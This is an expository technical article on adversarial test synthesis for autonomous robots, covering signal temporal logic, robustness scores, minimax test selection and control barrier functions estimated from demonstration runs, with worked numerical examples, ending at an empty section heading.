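# Adversarial test generation for autonomous systems as a minimax game against temporal-logic specifications

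## Background: testing an autonomous system against a written specification

Adversarial test generation is the deliberate choice of test conditions that make a machine's task as hard as possible. For example, a small wheeled robot might have to cross a room and reach a goal within 30 seconds without touching an obstacle. Its makers have written a controller, the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and a separate tester decides where to put the obstacle. The tester learns almost nothing by putting it in a far corner, and nothing by putting it on top of the goal, since no robot could then pass the test. The useful positions lie between these extremes, and the tester must calculate them without seeing inside the controller.

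### The robot, the tester and the environment

Engineers call the robot and its controller together the system under test. The tester's settings for the surroundings are a list of numbers called the test parameters, written $d$. For one round obstacle, $d$ contains the two coordinates of its centre and its radius. *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2023) divides the state of the world during a test into the system's own state $x$, the test parameters $d$, and a remainder $w$ that nobody can model well enough to control, such as friction, signal delays and motor constants. Because of $w$, two runs with the same $d$ can end differently.

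In a static test, the tester fixes $d$ before the robot sets off. Badithela and Murray (2021) build tests of this kind in *Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems*. They represent the robot's high-level decisions and its surroundings as a graph, and an optimisation program deletes connections until the robot can reach its goal only by showing the behaviour the tester wants to see. The deletions act like walls that stay in place whatever the robot does. In a time-varying test, $d$ changes during the run as the obstacle moves, and the obstacle can respond to the robot's position.

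Testers often have to work without the controller's code. *ROVER* (Sakano, An et al., 2025) models its method on certification, where regulators often judge a robot by its observable behaviour without seeing its software. Access to the code would not always help. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2021) counts a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, and it puts neural networks with millions of parameters in that class.

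In the minimax method, the tester's ignorance is narrower than this. The tester does not know the controller but does know, at least roughly, how fast the robot can move and in which directions. A method that needs no knowledge of the controller may still depend heavily on a model of the robot.

Verification proves that a system meets its specification under every condition in some allowed set, while testing checks only a finite number of runs. According to Corso and colleagues, formal verification can find a failure where one exists or prove that there is none, but it needs a model of the system and often struggles with large systems. Testing can handle large systems but gives weaker guarantees. A single failed run shows that the robot can fail, but even a hundred passes don't show that it will pass at the next obstacle position. If failures are rare, randomly drawn positions may miss them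 for a long time, so the tester's choice of runs strongly affects how soon a failure is found.

### Signal temporal logic

The requirement "Reach the goal within 30 seconds and never touch an obstacle" leaves open whether the robot must stop at the goal or may drive through it, and whether the ban on touching obstacles ends once it arrives. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language in which such requirements have only one meaning. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced STL for signals, which are quantities that vary over time, such as a robot's position.

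The smallest formula is a predicate $\mu$, which is true whenever some function of the state is at least zero: $p(x) \ge 0$. Larger formulas come from smaller ones by this grammar:

$$\psi ::= \mu \;\mid\; \neg\psi \;\mid\; \psi_1 \wedge \psi_2 \;\mid\; \psi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi_2$$

The signs $\neg$ and $\wedge$ mean "not" and "and". The formula $\psi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi_2$, read "until", means that $\psi_2$ becomes true at some moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now, and that $\psi_1$ holds up to that moment. Two operators derived from "until" do most of the work in robotics:

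- $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$, "eventually": $\psi$ holds at some moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now. It abbreviates $\text{true}\;\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$.
- $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$, "always": $\psi$ holds at every moment of that interval. It abbreviates $\neg\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\neg\psi$, that is, there is no moment at which $\psi$ fails.

Corso and colleagues illustrate "always" with an example from aviation in which two aircraft must never be both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

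For the robot, measure positions in metres and treat the robot as a point. The goal is a disc of radius 1 around $g = (8, 0)$. The obstacle is also a disc of radius 1. Its size stays fixed, so that $d$ now stands for its centre alone. With a deadline of $T = 30$ seconds the requirement becomes

$$\psi = \mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}\,\big(1 - \lVert x - g\rVert \ge 0\big)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,\big(\lVert x - d\rVert - 1 \ge 0\big)$$

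where $\lVert x - g\rVert$ is the distance from the robot to the centre of the goal. The formula answers both questions. A single moment inside the goal disc is enough, so the robot may drive through. The ban on touching lasts the full 30 seconds, whether or not the robot has arrived. Strictly, the formula permits grazing the obstacle's edge, where the clearance is exactly zero.

A formula that joins one "eventually" with a deadline to any number of "always" conditions is called a timed reach-avoid specification. Akella and colleagues restrict their 2023 method to these specifications. They set no end time for the "always" conditions, which express safety, and they assume that the system can satisfy the whole formula, because every test would be hard if the task were impossible.

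The deadline lets a finite run show that the robot has failed to reach its goal. Without one, the robot might still arrive after the run ends. By contrast, a single collision refutes an "always" requirement to avoid collisions, but no finite run can confirm that requirement if it has no end time.

### Robustness, worked by hand

A verdict of true or false gives a tester little to steer by. A robot that clears the obstacle by a millimetre and one that clears it by two metres both pass, though the first is much closer to failing. Robustness replaces the verdict with a number. Fainekos and Pappas developed the idea in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, and in 2010 Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated it as a short set of rules. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis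 for robot planning and control*, give the same rules in a recent tutorial:

- the robustness of a predicate $p(x) \ge 0$ is the value of $p(x)$;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two values;
- "eventually" takes the largest value in its time interval;
- "always" takes the smallest.

A trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Sakano and colleagues count a robustness of exactly zero as satisfaction on the boundary, while *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive.

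Suppose the robot starts at $(0, 0)$ and a camera records its position every ten seconds. The table shows one path past two different obstacles. The goal margin is $1 - \lVert x - g\rVert$ and the clearance is $\lVert x - d\rVert - 1$, both in metres.

| Time (s) | Position | Goal margin | Clearance, obstacle at (4, 0) | Clearance, obstacle at (4, 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −7 | 3 | 4.3 |
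| 10 | (4, 3) | −4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 20 | (8, 3) | −2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 30 | (8, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4.3 |

In the first case, the obstacle is at $(4, 0)$, on the straight line to the goal. "Eventually" takes the largest goal margin, 1, and "always" takes the smallest clearance, 2. "And" takes the smaller of these, so the robustness is 1 and the robot passes.

Now the tester moves the obstacle to $(4, 3.5)$. The robot drives the same path because its controller only repeats a memorised detour. The goal part is still 1, but the smallest clearance is −0.5, so the robustness is −0.5 and the run violates the specification by half a metre.

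Donzé and Maler restate a theorem of Fainekos and Pappas that a passing trajectory with robustness $r$ still passes under any disturbance that shifts every predicate's value by less than $r$ at every moment. In the example, moving the robot changes its distance to the goal or the obstacle by at most the distance moved, so the passing run would still have passed if the robot had been anywhere within a metre of each recorded position.

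The robustness value can still be misleading. *RTAMT* (2025), which describes a software tool for computing robustness, points out that discrete-time calculations use only the sampled instants. If the obstacle is at $(6, 3)$ and the robot drives straight from one recorded position to the next, it is two metres from the obstacle's centre at seconds 10 and 20. The clearance is 1 both times, so the robustness of the record is again 1, even though the robot drives through the middle of the obstacle between those samples.

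Robustness can also fail to show that a system barely met a deadline. A robot that reaches the centre of the goal at second 12 and waits there gets the same goal score as one that arrives at the last instant. Donzé and Maler identify this weakness and define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events could shift earlier or later before the verdict changed. Both parts of the robot's formula are in metres, but if a formula mixed metres with radians per second, the choice of units would also partly determine the minimum. For this reason, Sakano and colleagues interpret robustness one rule at a time.

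Their work also shows a limit of scoring runs after they finish. In one experiment, they recorded 100 runs of a learned driving policy in the video game *Mario Kart*, all in the same unchanging environment, and used robustness to measure how badly the policy broke rules such as a speed limit. They do not say which environments a tester should try.

A tester can use robustness to choose $d$ by searching for the one whose run scores lowest. Existing falsification tools do this, mostly by simulating the system together with its controller. The simulation has to include the controller because the score is computed from the whole trajectory, which depends on what the controller does. A tester who has no controller to simulate must find another quantity to minimise.

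### Minimax and the order of moves

A tester can work out the robot's possible actions without knowing which one it will choose. Suppose the obstacle can go at A or B, and the robot has two safe routes, north and south. For each combination, the outcome is the robot's progress towards the goal over the next few seconds, in metres.

| | Robot goes north | Robot goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle at A | 1 | 4 |
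| Obstacle at B | 3 | 2 |

A tester who assumes the robot will respond as well as it can places the obstacle at B, where the robot can gain at most 3. The smallest number in the table, 1, is under A, but with the obstacle there the robot can go south and gain 4. This is a minimax problem, in which the tester finds the robot's maximum gain for each placement and chooses the placement that makes this maximum smallest.

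Reverse the order and the result changes. If the robot has to commit itself to a route before the tester places the obstacle, going north guarantees it only 1 and going south guarantees it 2. It goes south, the tester picks B, and the robot gains 2. Writing $v(d,u)$ for the entry under obstacle position $d$ and robot action $u$,

$$\min_{d}\,\max_{u}\; v(d,u) = 3, \qquad \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\; v(d,u) = 2.$$

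The player who moves second knows the other's move, so they do at least as well as they would by moving first. In any table, the left-hand value is therefore at least as large as the right-hand value, and in some tables the two are equal.

Akella and colleagues use the left-hand order. The tester sets the parameters, and the calculation then assumes the robot takes the best action among those that keep it safe. This is a cautious way to look for hard tests, because a low minimax value means the situation itself is difficult and no safe action would have produced more progress. In a time-varying test, the tester repeats the calculation as the robot moves, so the obstacle's position depends on the robot's state and the tester doesn't need to predict what the robot's controller will do next.

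The same caution can lead the tester to choose the wrong test for a particular controller, as the table also shows. A faulty controller that always goes north would gain 3 with the obstacle at B and only 1 with the obstacle at A. A is therefore the test that would expose it, but the minimax tester still chooses B.

### Where the method came from

Prithvi Akella, Mohamadreza Ahmadi, Richard Murray and Aaron Ames proposed the approach in *Formal Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems based on Control Barrier Functions*, a paper for the 2020 Conference on Decision and Control. Their tester starts with recordings of the robot succeeding at its task and fits barrier functions to them (functions of the state that are non-negative where a requirement holds). It then uses these functions in a minimax game to choose the test parameters. In the 2020 paper, a requirement that something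 "eventually" happen had no deadline. Their 2023 preprint added one, and also covered discrete-time systems and tests whose permitted range changes during a run. *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* published the final version under the preprint's title in April 2025.

Their criticism of earlier work changed somewhat between the papers. In 2020, Akella and colleagues objected that most existing methods were hard to transfer to another robot or test site because they relied on a model of the particular system and searched exhaustively. One method they reviewed adapted by sampling successively harder tests, but it also needed an accurate system model. They said that a framework combining adversarial tests with formal guarantees was still missing, citing *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018).

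By 2023, Akella and colleagues were criticizing earlier tests as mostly "controller-specific" and "static". Those tests searched for one fixed setting that caused problems for one given controller. Akella and colleagues wanted tests that change while the system runs and require no knowledge of its controller. They justified the second aim by arguing that what is difficult for a system to achieve should not depend on its controller.

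That is persuasive for the physical machine. An obstacle on the straight line to the goal makes the task harder for any controller, so a test chosen for that reason can serve as a common benchmark. It is much less persuasive as an account of where a given controller will fail. With the obstacle at $(4, 3.5)$, the straight line to the goal was clear by two and a half metres and almost any sensible controller would have passed, but the robot with the memorised detour hit the obstacle.

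## How barrier functions stand in for the specification

To replace robustness, Akella and colleagues need a number that depends only on where the robot is and what it could do next. They take it from control barrier functions, which control engineers normally use to keep a machine inside a safe region.

### The barrier condition

The method starts from a model of how the robot's state changes:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

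Here $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state and $u$ is the input, such as a wheel speed. The drift $f(x)$ is the rate of change when the input is zero, as when a drone falls with its motors off. The term $g(x)$ determines how the input changes the state. Engineers call this model control-affine because the input is only multiplied by $g(x)$, never squared or put inside a sine. For a robot that sets its velocity directly, the drift is zero and the model becomes $\dot{x} = u$. The tester must know $f$, $g$ and the set $\mathcal{U}$ of inputs the motors can produce.

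Next comes a function $h$ that is non-negative on the region where the robot should stay and negative everywhere else. For the obstacle at $(4,0)$, the clearance $h(x) = \lVert x - d\rVert - 1$ will do. Its rate of change follows from the model by the chain rule:

$$\dot{h}(x,u) = \nabla h(x)\, f(x) + \nabla h(x)\, g(x)\,u$$

The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, at every state, some available input satisfies

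$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$.

A robot that starts inside the region can leave it only by crossing the boundary, where $h = 0$. The right-hand side of the condition is zero there, so an input that meets the condition cannot make $h$ fall. Inside the region, $h$ may fall, but the allowed rate shrinks as the robot approaches the boundary. With $\alpha(h) = \beta h$, the condition guarantees $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\beta t}$, which stays positive. For systems that move in steps, a similar condition limits how much $h$ can drop in one step.

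The slope $\beta$ sets how late the robot may brake. Suppose the robot drives straight at the obstacle with a top speed of 0.5 metres per second. If $\beta = 1$, it may keep full speed until the clearance is half a metre, and at 10 centimetres it must be down to 0.1 metres per second. If $\beta = 0.1$, it must start slowing five metres away, and if $\beta = 100$, it may wait until the last five millimetres. Akella and colleagues used 100 in their 2020 simulations because a large slope requires fewer assumptions about how the robot behaves near an obstacle. A controller that brakes late is still safe, so a tester who wants to allow for every safe controller shouldn't rule it out. But no real robot can stop in five millimetres from any useful speed, so a large slope also allows for braking that the robot may not be capable of.

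Some functions describe the right region but don't meet the definition of a barrier function. *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (Clark, 2021) proves that, if inputs have no limits, a function $h$ qualifies for keeping a system inside its region unless the boundary contains a point where the input has no immediate effect on $h$ and the drift decreases $h$. A car approaching a wall has this problem. Its input is acceleration, which changes the speed at once but the position only later, so the first derivative of the clearance doesn't contain the input. The number of derivatives needed before the input appears is called the relative degree. High-order barrier functions handle larger relative degrees with a chain of conditions, one for each derivative. Akella and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by modelling robots whose inputs are velocities.

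### From "always" and "eventually" to the sign of a function

Write $h^G$ for the barrier function of a safety condition and $h^F$ for that of the goal. The translation from signal temporal logic is then short:

- "always safe" becomes $h^G(x(t), d) \ge 0$ at every moment;
- "eventually at the goal" becomes $h^F(x(t)) \ge 0$ at some moment before the deadline.

This step loses nothing as long as each function is non-negative on exactly the region named in the formula. Unlike the formula, the barrier property also guarantees that the robot has an input that keeps the condition true. Akella and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a safe state outside the goal, since otherwise it would have failed or succeeded before moving.

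For "eventually", the ordinary barrier condition is too weak. Outside the goal, $h^F$ is negative and the condition forces it to rise, but the required rate shrinks as $h^F$ approaches zero. In the running example, the goal margin starts at −7. With $\beta = 0.1$, a robot that only just meets the condition has a margin of −0.35 after 30 seconds and −0.02 after a minute, and it never reaches the goal. A simulation in *High Order Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) shows the same effect in a steered robot. The robot entered its target region when the condition used cube roots, but never when it used linear or quadratic terms, and in some quadratic cases it settled far away.

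Roots work because they shrink more slowly near zero. A finite-time barrier function uses $\alpha(h) = \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(h)\,|h|^{\rho}$, with $\gamma > 0$ and $\rho$ at least 0 but less than 1. Srinivasan, Coogan and Egerstedt (2018), in *Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Finite Time Control Barrier Certificates*, used such functions to steer groups of robots, and the 2020 testing paper took up the same arrival-time formula:

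$$T = \frac{|h(x_0)|^{1-\rho}}{\gamma\,(1-\rho)}$$

For a starting margin of −7, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, this gives $\sqrt{7}/0.1 \approx 26.5$ seconds, just inside the 30-second deadline.

The finite-time condition is stricter than the formula it replaces. It requires the robot to stay in the goal after arrival, while the formula lets it drive through. It also requires a minimum speed, which is 0.53 metres per second at the start with the numbers above. A robot with a top speed of 0.5 fails the condition immediately, even though it could cover the seven metres in 14 seconds. In *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify this conflict with input limits as a general weakness of finite-time conditions, along with a tendency to make the robot chatter back and forth at the boundary. They instead aim for a smaller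 region inside the goal, where $h \ge r$ for some positive $r$. The robot approaches the edge of this region without ever reaching it, but enters the actual goal on the way, at a time they can calculate. They choose $r$ and the slope so that the condition never requires more than the motors can deliver.

### The two functions for a small wheeled robot

In the 2023 paper, the first worked example is a unicycle, a robot that drives forwards or backwards and turns but cannot slide sideways. Its state is a position $p$ and a heading $\theta$. Its inputs are a forward speed $u_1$ between −0.2 and 0.2 and a turning rate $u_2$ between −1 and 1. The goal is a disc of radius 0.25 around $g$, and the robot must stay at least 0.175 from the obstacle's centre $o$:

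$$h^F = 0.25^2 - \lVert p - g\rVert^2, \qquad h^G = \lVert p - o\rVert^2 - 0.175^2$$

Squaring the distances makes both functions smooth everywhere, even at the centre of a disc, where a plain distance has a sharp point.

Put the robot at the origin, facing a goal at $(0.7, 0)$, with the obstacle directly in its path at $(0.2, 0)$. Then $h^F = 0.0625 - 0.49 = -0.4275$, so the robot has not arrived, and $h^G = 0.04 - 0.0306 = 0.0094$, so it is safe, but only just: the gap is 0.025. Driving forwards at speed $u_1$ changes the functions at the rates

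$$\dot{h}^F = 1.4\,u_1, \qquad \dot{h}^G = -0.4\,u_1$$

Akella and colleagues use a slope of 10 in this example. The safety condition is then $0.4\,u_1 \le 0.094$, which allows any speed up to 0.234. The robot's top speed is 0.2, so the condition doesn't slow it, and its best rate of progress is 0.28, the same as without the obstacle. If the slope were 1, the speed limit would drop to 0.023 and the best rate to 0.033. The game scores each obstacle position by this best rate, so the tester's choice of slope can determine whether an obstacle right in front of the robot counts as difficult. A steep slope lets the calculation cover controllers that brake late, but obstacles then don't affect the score until they almost touch the robot.

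If the robot instead faces north, driving forwards does not bring it closer to the goal at that instant, and turning changes only its heading, so $\dot{h}^F = 0$ whatever the input. The definition of a control barrier function requires an input that makes $h^F$ rise outside the goal, so strictly $h^F$ is not one at this state, although the paper treats it as one. The robot can easily reach the goal by turning first, but an instantaneous measure does not count turning as progress. Every obstacle position that leaves the robot a safe input therefore scores zero, and the tester cannot use the measure to find the worst one.

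### Why the method does not use robustness

In the running example, the goal margin and the clearance are the robustness values of the two predicates, and they can also serve as barrier functions. The robustness approach combines them into one score for the whole run, while the barrier approach keeps them separate and evaluates how fast each could change at the current moment.

Akella and colleagues give two reasons for their choice. First, robustness is often not differentiable. If a robot is equally far from two obstacles, its minimum clearance falls whether it steps left or right, so the minimum has no single slope at that point. Second, they need an instantaneous measure to build tests that change during a run.

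The second reason is stronger because smooth approximations of the minimum, which Tumova and colleagues describe in their tutorial, can remove the kink but not the dependence on the whole trajectory. By contrast, the tester can calculate $\dot{h}$ from the present state and a single input. Because the model is control-affine, $\dot{h}$ is also linear in that input, which makes the robot's best response easy to compute.

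### Which specifications fit

The 2020 method accepts specifications of the form

$$\Big[\bigvee_{i} \mathbf{F}\,\phi_i\Big] \wedge \Big[\bigwedge_{j} \mathbf{G}\,\omega_j\Big]$$

where $\bigvee$ means that at least one of the listed conditions holds and $\bigwedge$ means that all of them do. The robot must reach any one of several goals, with no deadline, and obey every safety condition. The 2023 form is the timed reach-avoid specification, with a single goal:

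$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,t_{\max}]}\,\mu \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{j} \mathbf{G}_{\infty}\,\omega_j$$

These forms cover much of everyday navigation, but not "visit the charging point, then the exit", "stay at the shelf for five seconds" or "don't enter the corridor until the light is green".

The deadline in the 2023 form has surprisingly little effect. To connect the goal to its barrier function, Akella and colleagues require

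$$\dot{h}^F \ge -\alpha(h^F) + \tau$$

for some positive $\tau$. With a linear $\alpha$ of slope $k$, this is the same condition that Li and colleagues use, with $\tau = kr$, so their formula shows how large $\tau$ has to be. For a starting margin of −7 and $k = 0.1$, the slowest robot that meets the condition arrives after 29 seconds if $\tau = 0.04$ but after 43 seconds if $\tau = 0.01$. A positive $\tau$ guarantees arrival, then, but only a large enough one guarantees arrival within 30 seconds.

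The game does not use $\tau$. Its payoff is the best achievable $\dot{h}^F$, and subtracting a constant from every payoff doesn't change the tester's choice. The game also omits the deadline $t_{\max}$ and the time already elapsed, so the tester would place the obstacle in the same spot whether the robot had 30 seconds or 30 minutes left. The robots in the paper's worked examples (a unicycle, a robot on a grid and a four-legged robot) all have unlimited time to reach their goals.

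A tester can still check the deadline separately. If the goal margin is −4 with ten seconds left, the robot must average 0.4 metres per second. If the hardest obstacle position limits the robot to 0.3, it is falling behind, though it may catch up after passing the obstacle.

### Barrier functions for more of signal temporal logic

The usual way to build time into a barrier function is to subtract a schedule, $b(x,t) = h(x) - \gamma(t)$, where $\gamma(t)$ is the margin the robot must have by time $t$. Tumova and colleagues note that a straight line or an exponential curve is enough for simple "eventually" and "always" formulas. In the example, $\gamma$ could rise in a straight line from −7 at the start to 0 at second 30. If the robot keeps $b$ non-negative, it stays on schedule and meets its deadline.

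This would let a tester check continuously whether the system is behind schedule, but it wouldn't change the test. The rate of change of $b$ is $\dot{h}^F$ minus the slope of the schedule. That slope is the same for every input and every obstacle position, so, like $\tau$, it doesn't affect which choices are optimal in the game. For the deadline to affect where the obstacle goes, the tester would have to look further ahead than the next instant.

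The rate of change of a time-varying barrier includes a term for how the barrier changes while the robot stands still. The safety conditions in the 2023 game lack this term. Their rate $\dot{h}^G$ includes only the robot's own motion and treats the obstacle as fixed, so a robot can satisfy the safety condition at every instant and still be hit by an approaching obstacle. Adding a term for the obstacle's velocity would fix this. Akella and colleagues suggest a related change, which is to add the environment's state to the robot's if the environment has limits on its own motion.

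Sequences of tasks are harder to encode because one temporal operator sits inside another, as in "eventually reach A and, after that, eventually reach B". *Disturbance Rejection Control under Nested Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) builds controllers for such nested formulas recursively. Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, cover all of signal temporal logic. They compute a ball whose centre and radius change over time, such that any path that stays inside it satisfies the formula, and the barrier function measures how far inside the ball the robot is. One of their simulations uses a mission that a reach-avoid specification cannot express, in which a quadrotor circles a building, reaching each of three targets six to seven seconds after the previous one, and then lands between seconds 48 and 50.

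The ball suits a designer, who needs only one good route, but a tester needs to know whether any route is left. If an obstacle pushes the robot out of a ball that passes to the north, the robot may still succeed by going south, so leaving the ball doesn't count as failure. The ball also depends on where the obstacles are, so the tester must compute a new one for each position considered. On four benchmark tasks, the computation took between 0.35 and 0.5 seconds. That is fast for planning a mission, but comparing 100 obstacle positions would take more than half a minute, far too long for an obstacle that must respond to a moving robot. Das and colleagues also leave limits on the inputs to future work, but those limits determine what the robot can do in the minimax game.

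Malik (2026), in *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety*, instead uses a barrier that does not depend on time. It converts a requirement to stay safe for a limited time into a fixed extra distance. Two robots that must stay one metre apart for the next 0.35 seconds, each with a top speed of one metre per second, could close 0.7 metres in that time, so they need a separation of 1.7 metres now. In Malik's simulation, a single backward clock correction of 0.9 seconds caused a collision under a time-varying barrier but not under the fixed one. That could matter to a tester who drives several obstacle robots over a wireless network. But the extra distance grows with the time span. At 0.5 metres per second, staying clear of a fixed obstacle for 30 seconds would take 15 metres, almost twice the distance to the goal. Akella and colleagues have little need for this conversion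 because their safety conditions never expire.

*Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the testing problem. It uses the same family of specifications and enforces the deadline. At each moment, its method simulates a backup controller for the time remaining and allows only inputs after which the backup could still reach the goal in time. As the deadline approaches, the simulated period shortens and the set of acceptable states shrinks until only the goal is left. In a six-second simulation with two goals, due by seconds 3 and 6, the robot reached them at 2.77 and 5.76 seconds and avoided the obstacle throughout.

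A tester could use the same idea to find obstacle positions from which the backup controller can no longer meet the deadline. The test would be sensitive to time and still wouldn't require the code of the system under test. But the measure of difficulty would depend on the backup controller, and a failure would prove only that this one controller couldn't meet the deadline. The original game avoids that dependence by considering every safe input, although only for the next instant.

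## Estimating approximate barrier functions from demonstrations

Every barrier function so far has contained a radius that the tester already knew. In 2020, Akella and colleagues instead estimated these functions from recordings of successful runs. They used a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software solves these quickly, even with thousands of unknowns.

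### The linear program

The tester first records successful runs. Run $i$ consists of the states $x^i_0, \dots, x^i_{T_i}$ and the inputs the robot applied. Every state is safe, and the run ends as soon as the robot enters the goal, so only the last state lies in the goal.

Next, the tester chooses continuously differentiable candidate functions $h_1, \dots, h_q$, which don't have to be barrier functions. For example, all polynomials up to some degree would work. For their robots, Akella and colleagues used $r - \lVert x - c\rVert$ for goals and $\lVert x - c\rVert - r$ for obstacles, where $c$ is a centre and $r$ a radius.

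The estimate is a weighted average of the candidates:

$$h^*(x) = \sum_{j} p_j\,h_j(x), \qquad p_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j p_j = 1$$

The program finds the weights that minimise

$$J(p) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{k=0}^{T_i}\sum_{j} p_j\,h_j(x^i_k)$$

Because of the minus sign, the best weights make the estimate as positive as possible, summed over all recorded states. Akella and colleagues chose this objective because a barrier function is positive where its requirement holds. The constraints depend on the type of requirement:

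- for a goal, $h^*(x^i_{T_i}) \ge 0$ at the end of every run;
- for a safety condition, $h^*(x^i_k) \ge 0$ at every step of every run.

The recorded inputs appear nowhere in the program, and neither does the model of the robot's motion.

### Three candidate radii

Suppose the tester knows the obstacle's centre and offers three candidate radii: 0.10, 0.175 and 0.25 metres. The table gives the value of each candidate at each of the five states in one short run.

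| Distance to obstacle's centre (m) | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.175 | Radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.025 | −0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.45 |
| Sum | 1.75 | 1.375 | 1.00 |

The objective is $-(1.75\,p_1 + 1.375\,p_2 + 1.00\,p_3)$, which is smallest when all the weight goes to the first candidate. The strictest constraint comes from the closest approach, $0.10\,p_1 + 0.025\,p_2 - 0.05\,p_3 \ge 0$, and the first candidate satisfies it easily. The estimated radius is 0.10.

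A weighted average of functions that share a centre is again a distance minus a radius, with $\bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$. For the five states above, the objective becomes $5\bar r - 2.25$, where 2.25 is the total recorded distance. The weights can't change that total, so minimising $J$ means choosing the smallest candidate radius, even if the tester had included one of one centimetre. The recordings matter only through the constraint $\bar r \le 0.20$, and they would affect the result only if the smallest candidate were larger than that.

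For a goal, the program instead selects the largest candidate radius, because $r - \lVert x-g\rVert$ increases with $r$. Suppose the robot's last three distances from the goal's centre are 0.30, 0.06 and 0.015 metres, and the candidate radii are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 metres. The program selects 0.08, but a goal of that size would have contained the robot at 0.06 metres, so the run should have stopped there. The tester could rule this out by also requiring $h^*$ to be negative at every step before the last, which is another linear constraint. The 2020 program omits this constraint, although its rule for ending runs provides the information needed to impose it.

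Akella and colleagues applied the program to twenty simulated runs of robots from the Robotarium, a remotely accessible robot laboratory at Georgia Tech. They report an obstacle radius of 0.175 and a goal radius of 0.02 but do not list the candidates. By the argument above, 0.175 must have been the smallest candidate radius for that obstacle centre, because a smaller one always improves the objective and never breaks a constraint. Likewise, 0.02 must have been the largest candidate for the goal. The twenty runs confirmed that no recorded state came closer than 0.175 to the obstacle's centre and that every run ended within 0.02 of the goal's centre, but they did not determine either number.

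Richer candidate sets bring other difficulties. Doubling a function leaves the region where it is positive unchanged but doubles its contribution to the objective. In the example, a candidate $2(\lVert x-d\rVert - 0.175)$ would sum to 2.75 and score higher than the candidate with radius 0.10, only because of its scale. Polynomials have the same problem because they can differ greatly in size. Averaging candidates with different centres can also eliminate the obstacle. For two circles of radius 0.175 with centres one metre apart, any point's distances to the two centres add up to at least one metre, so the equal-weight average of the two functions is at least $0.5 - 0.175 = 0.325$ everywhere. This average satisfies every safety constraint but classifies no point as unsafe.

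One recorded crash would help more than many more successful runs. If the robot had collided at a distance of 0.16 metres, the tester could require $h^* \le 0$ there, which means $\bar r \ge 0.16$. Together with the closest safe approach, this would place the radius between 0.16 and 0.20 metres. The program would return 0.16, for instance with a weight of 0.2 on the first candidate and 0.8 on the second. But the 2020 method uses only successful runs, so the tester cannot learn how much closer the robot could have gone without crashing.

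### What the estimate guarantees

Akella and colleagues prove that the estimate agrees with the specification at the recorded points. For safety, every recorded state is safe and has $h^* \ge 0$. For a goal, the final state of each run satisfies the goal and has $h^* \ge 0$. Elsewhere, $h^*$ may be positive where the robot would crash, or negative where it would be safe. The main theorem about their game requires the region where the function is nonnegative to exactly match the region that satisfies the specification, and they acknowledge that with estimated functions its results "cannot be guaranteed". They defend the estimates as useful for generating tests, but they base this on experience and do not prove it.

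The estimate may also fail the barrier condition, which requires an available input that keeps $h^*$ from falling too fast. This is a minor concern in the case study, because the modelled robots set their velocity directly and can always stop. Stopping keeps their distance to a fixed obstacle constant, so the condition holds throughout the safe region whatever the radius. But a car that drives at a constant one metre per second and can only steer loses clearance at that rate at the instant it heads straight at the obstacle, whichever way it turns the wheel. With a slope of 10, the condition then fails if the clearance is below 10 centimetres. The linear program would accept the same distance function for the car as for the robot that can stop, because it checks only the function's sign.

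The tester could check the condition at little extra cost. The gradient of $h^*$ is the weighted average of the candidates' gradients, so for a linear $\alpha$ with slope $\beta$ the requirement

$$\sum_j p_j\Big[\nabla h_j(x^i_k)\big(f(x^i_k) + g(x^i_k)\,u^i_k\big) + \beta\,h_j(x^i_k)\Big] \ge 0$$

is linear in the weights. The recordings already contain the inputs $u^i_k$, and the tester needs $f$ and $g$ for the game anyway. In the table's example, if the robot was approaching at 0.1 metres per second when it was 0.20 metres away, a slope of 10 would lower the upper limit on the radius from 0.20 to 0.19. This would still check the condition only at recorded states, and it would do nothing to stop the objective from selecting the smallest radius.

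### How a wrong radius changes the tests and the verdict

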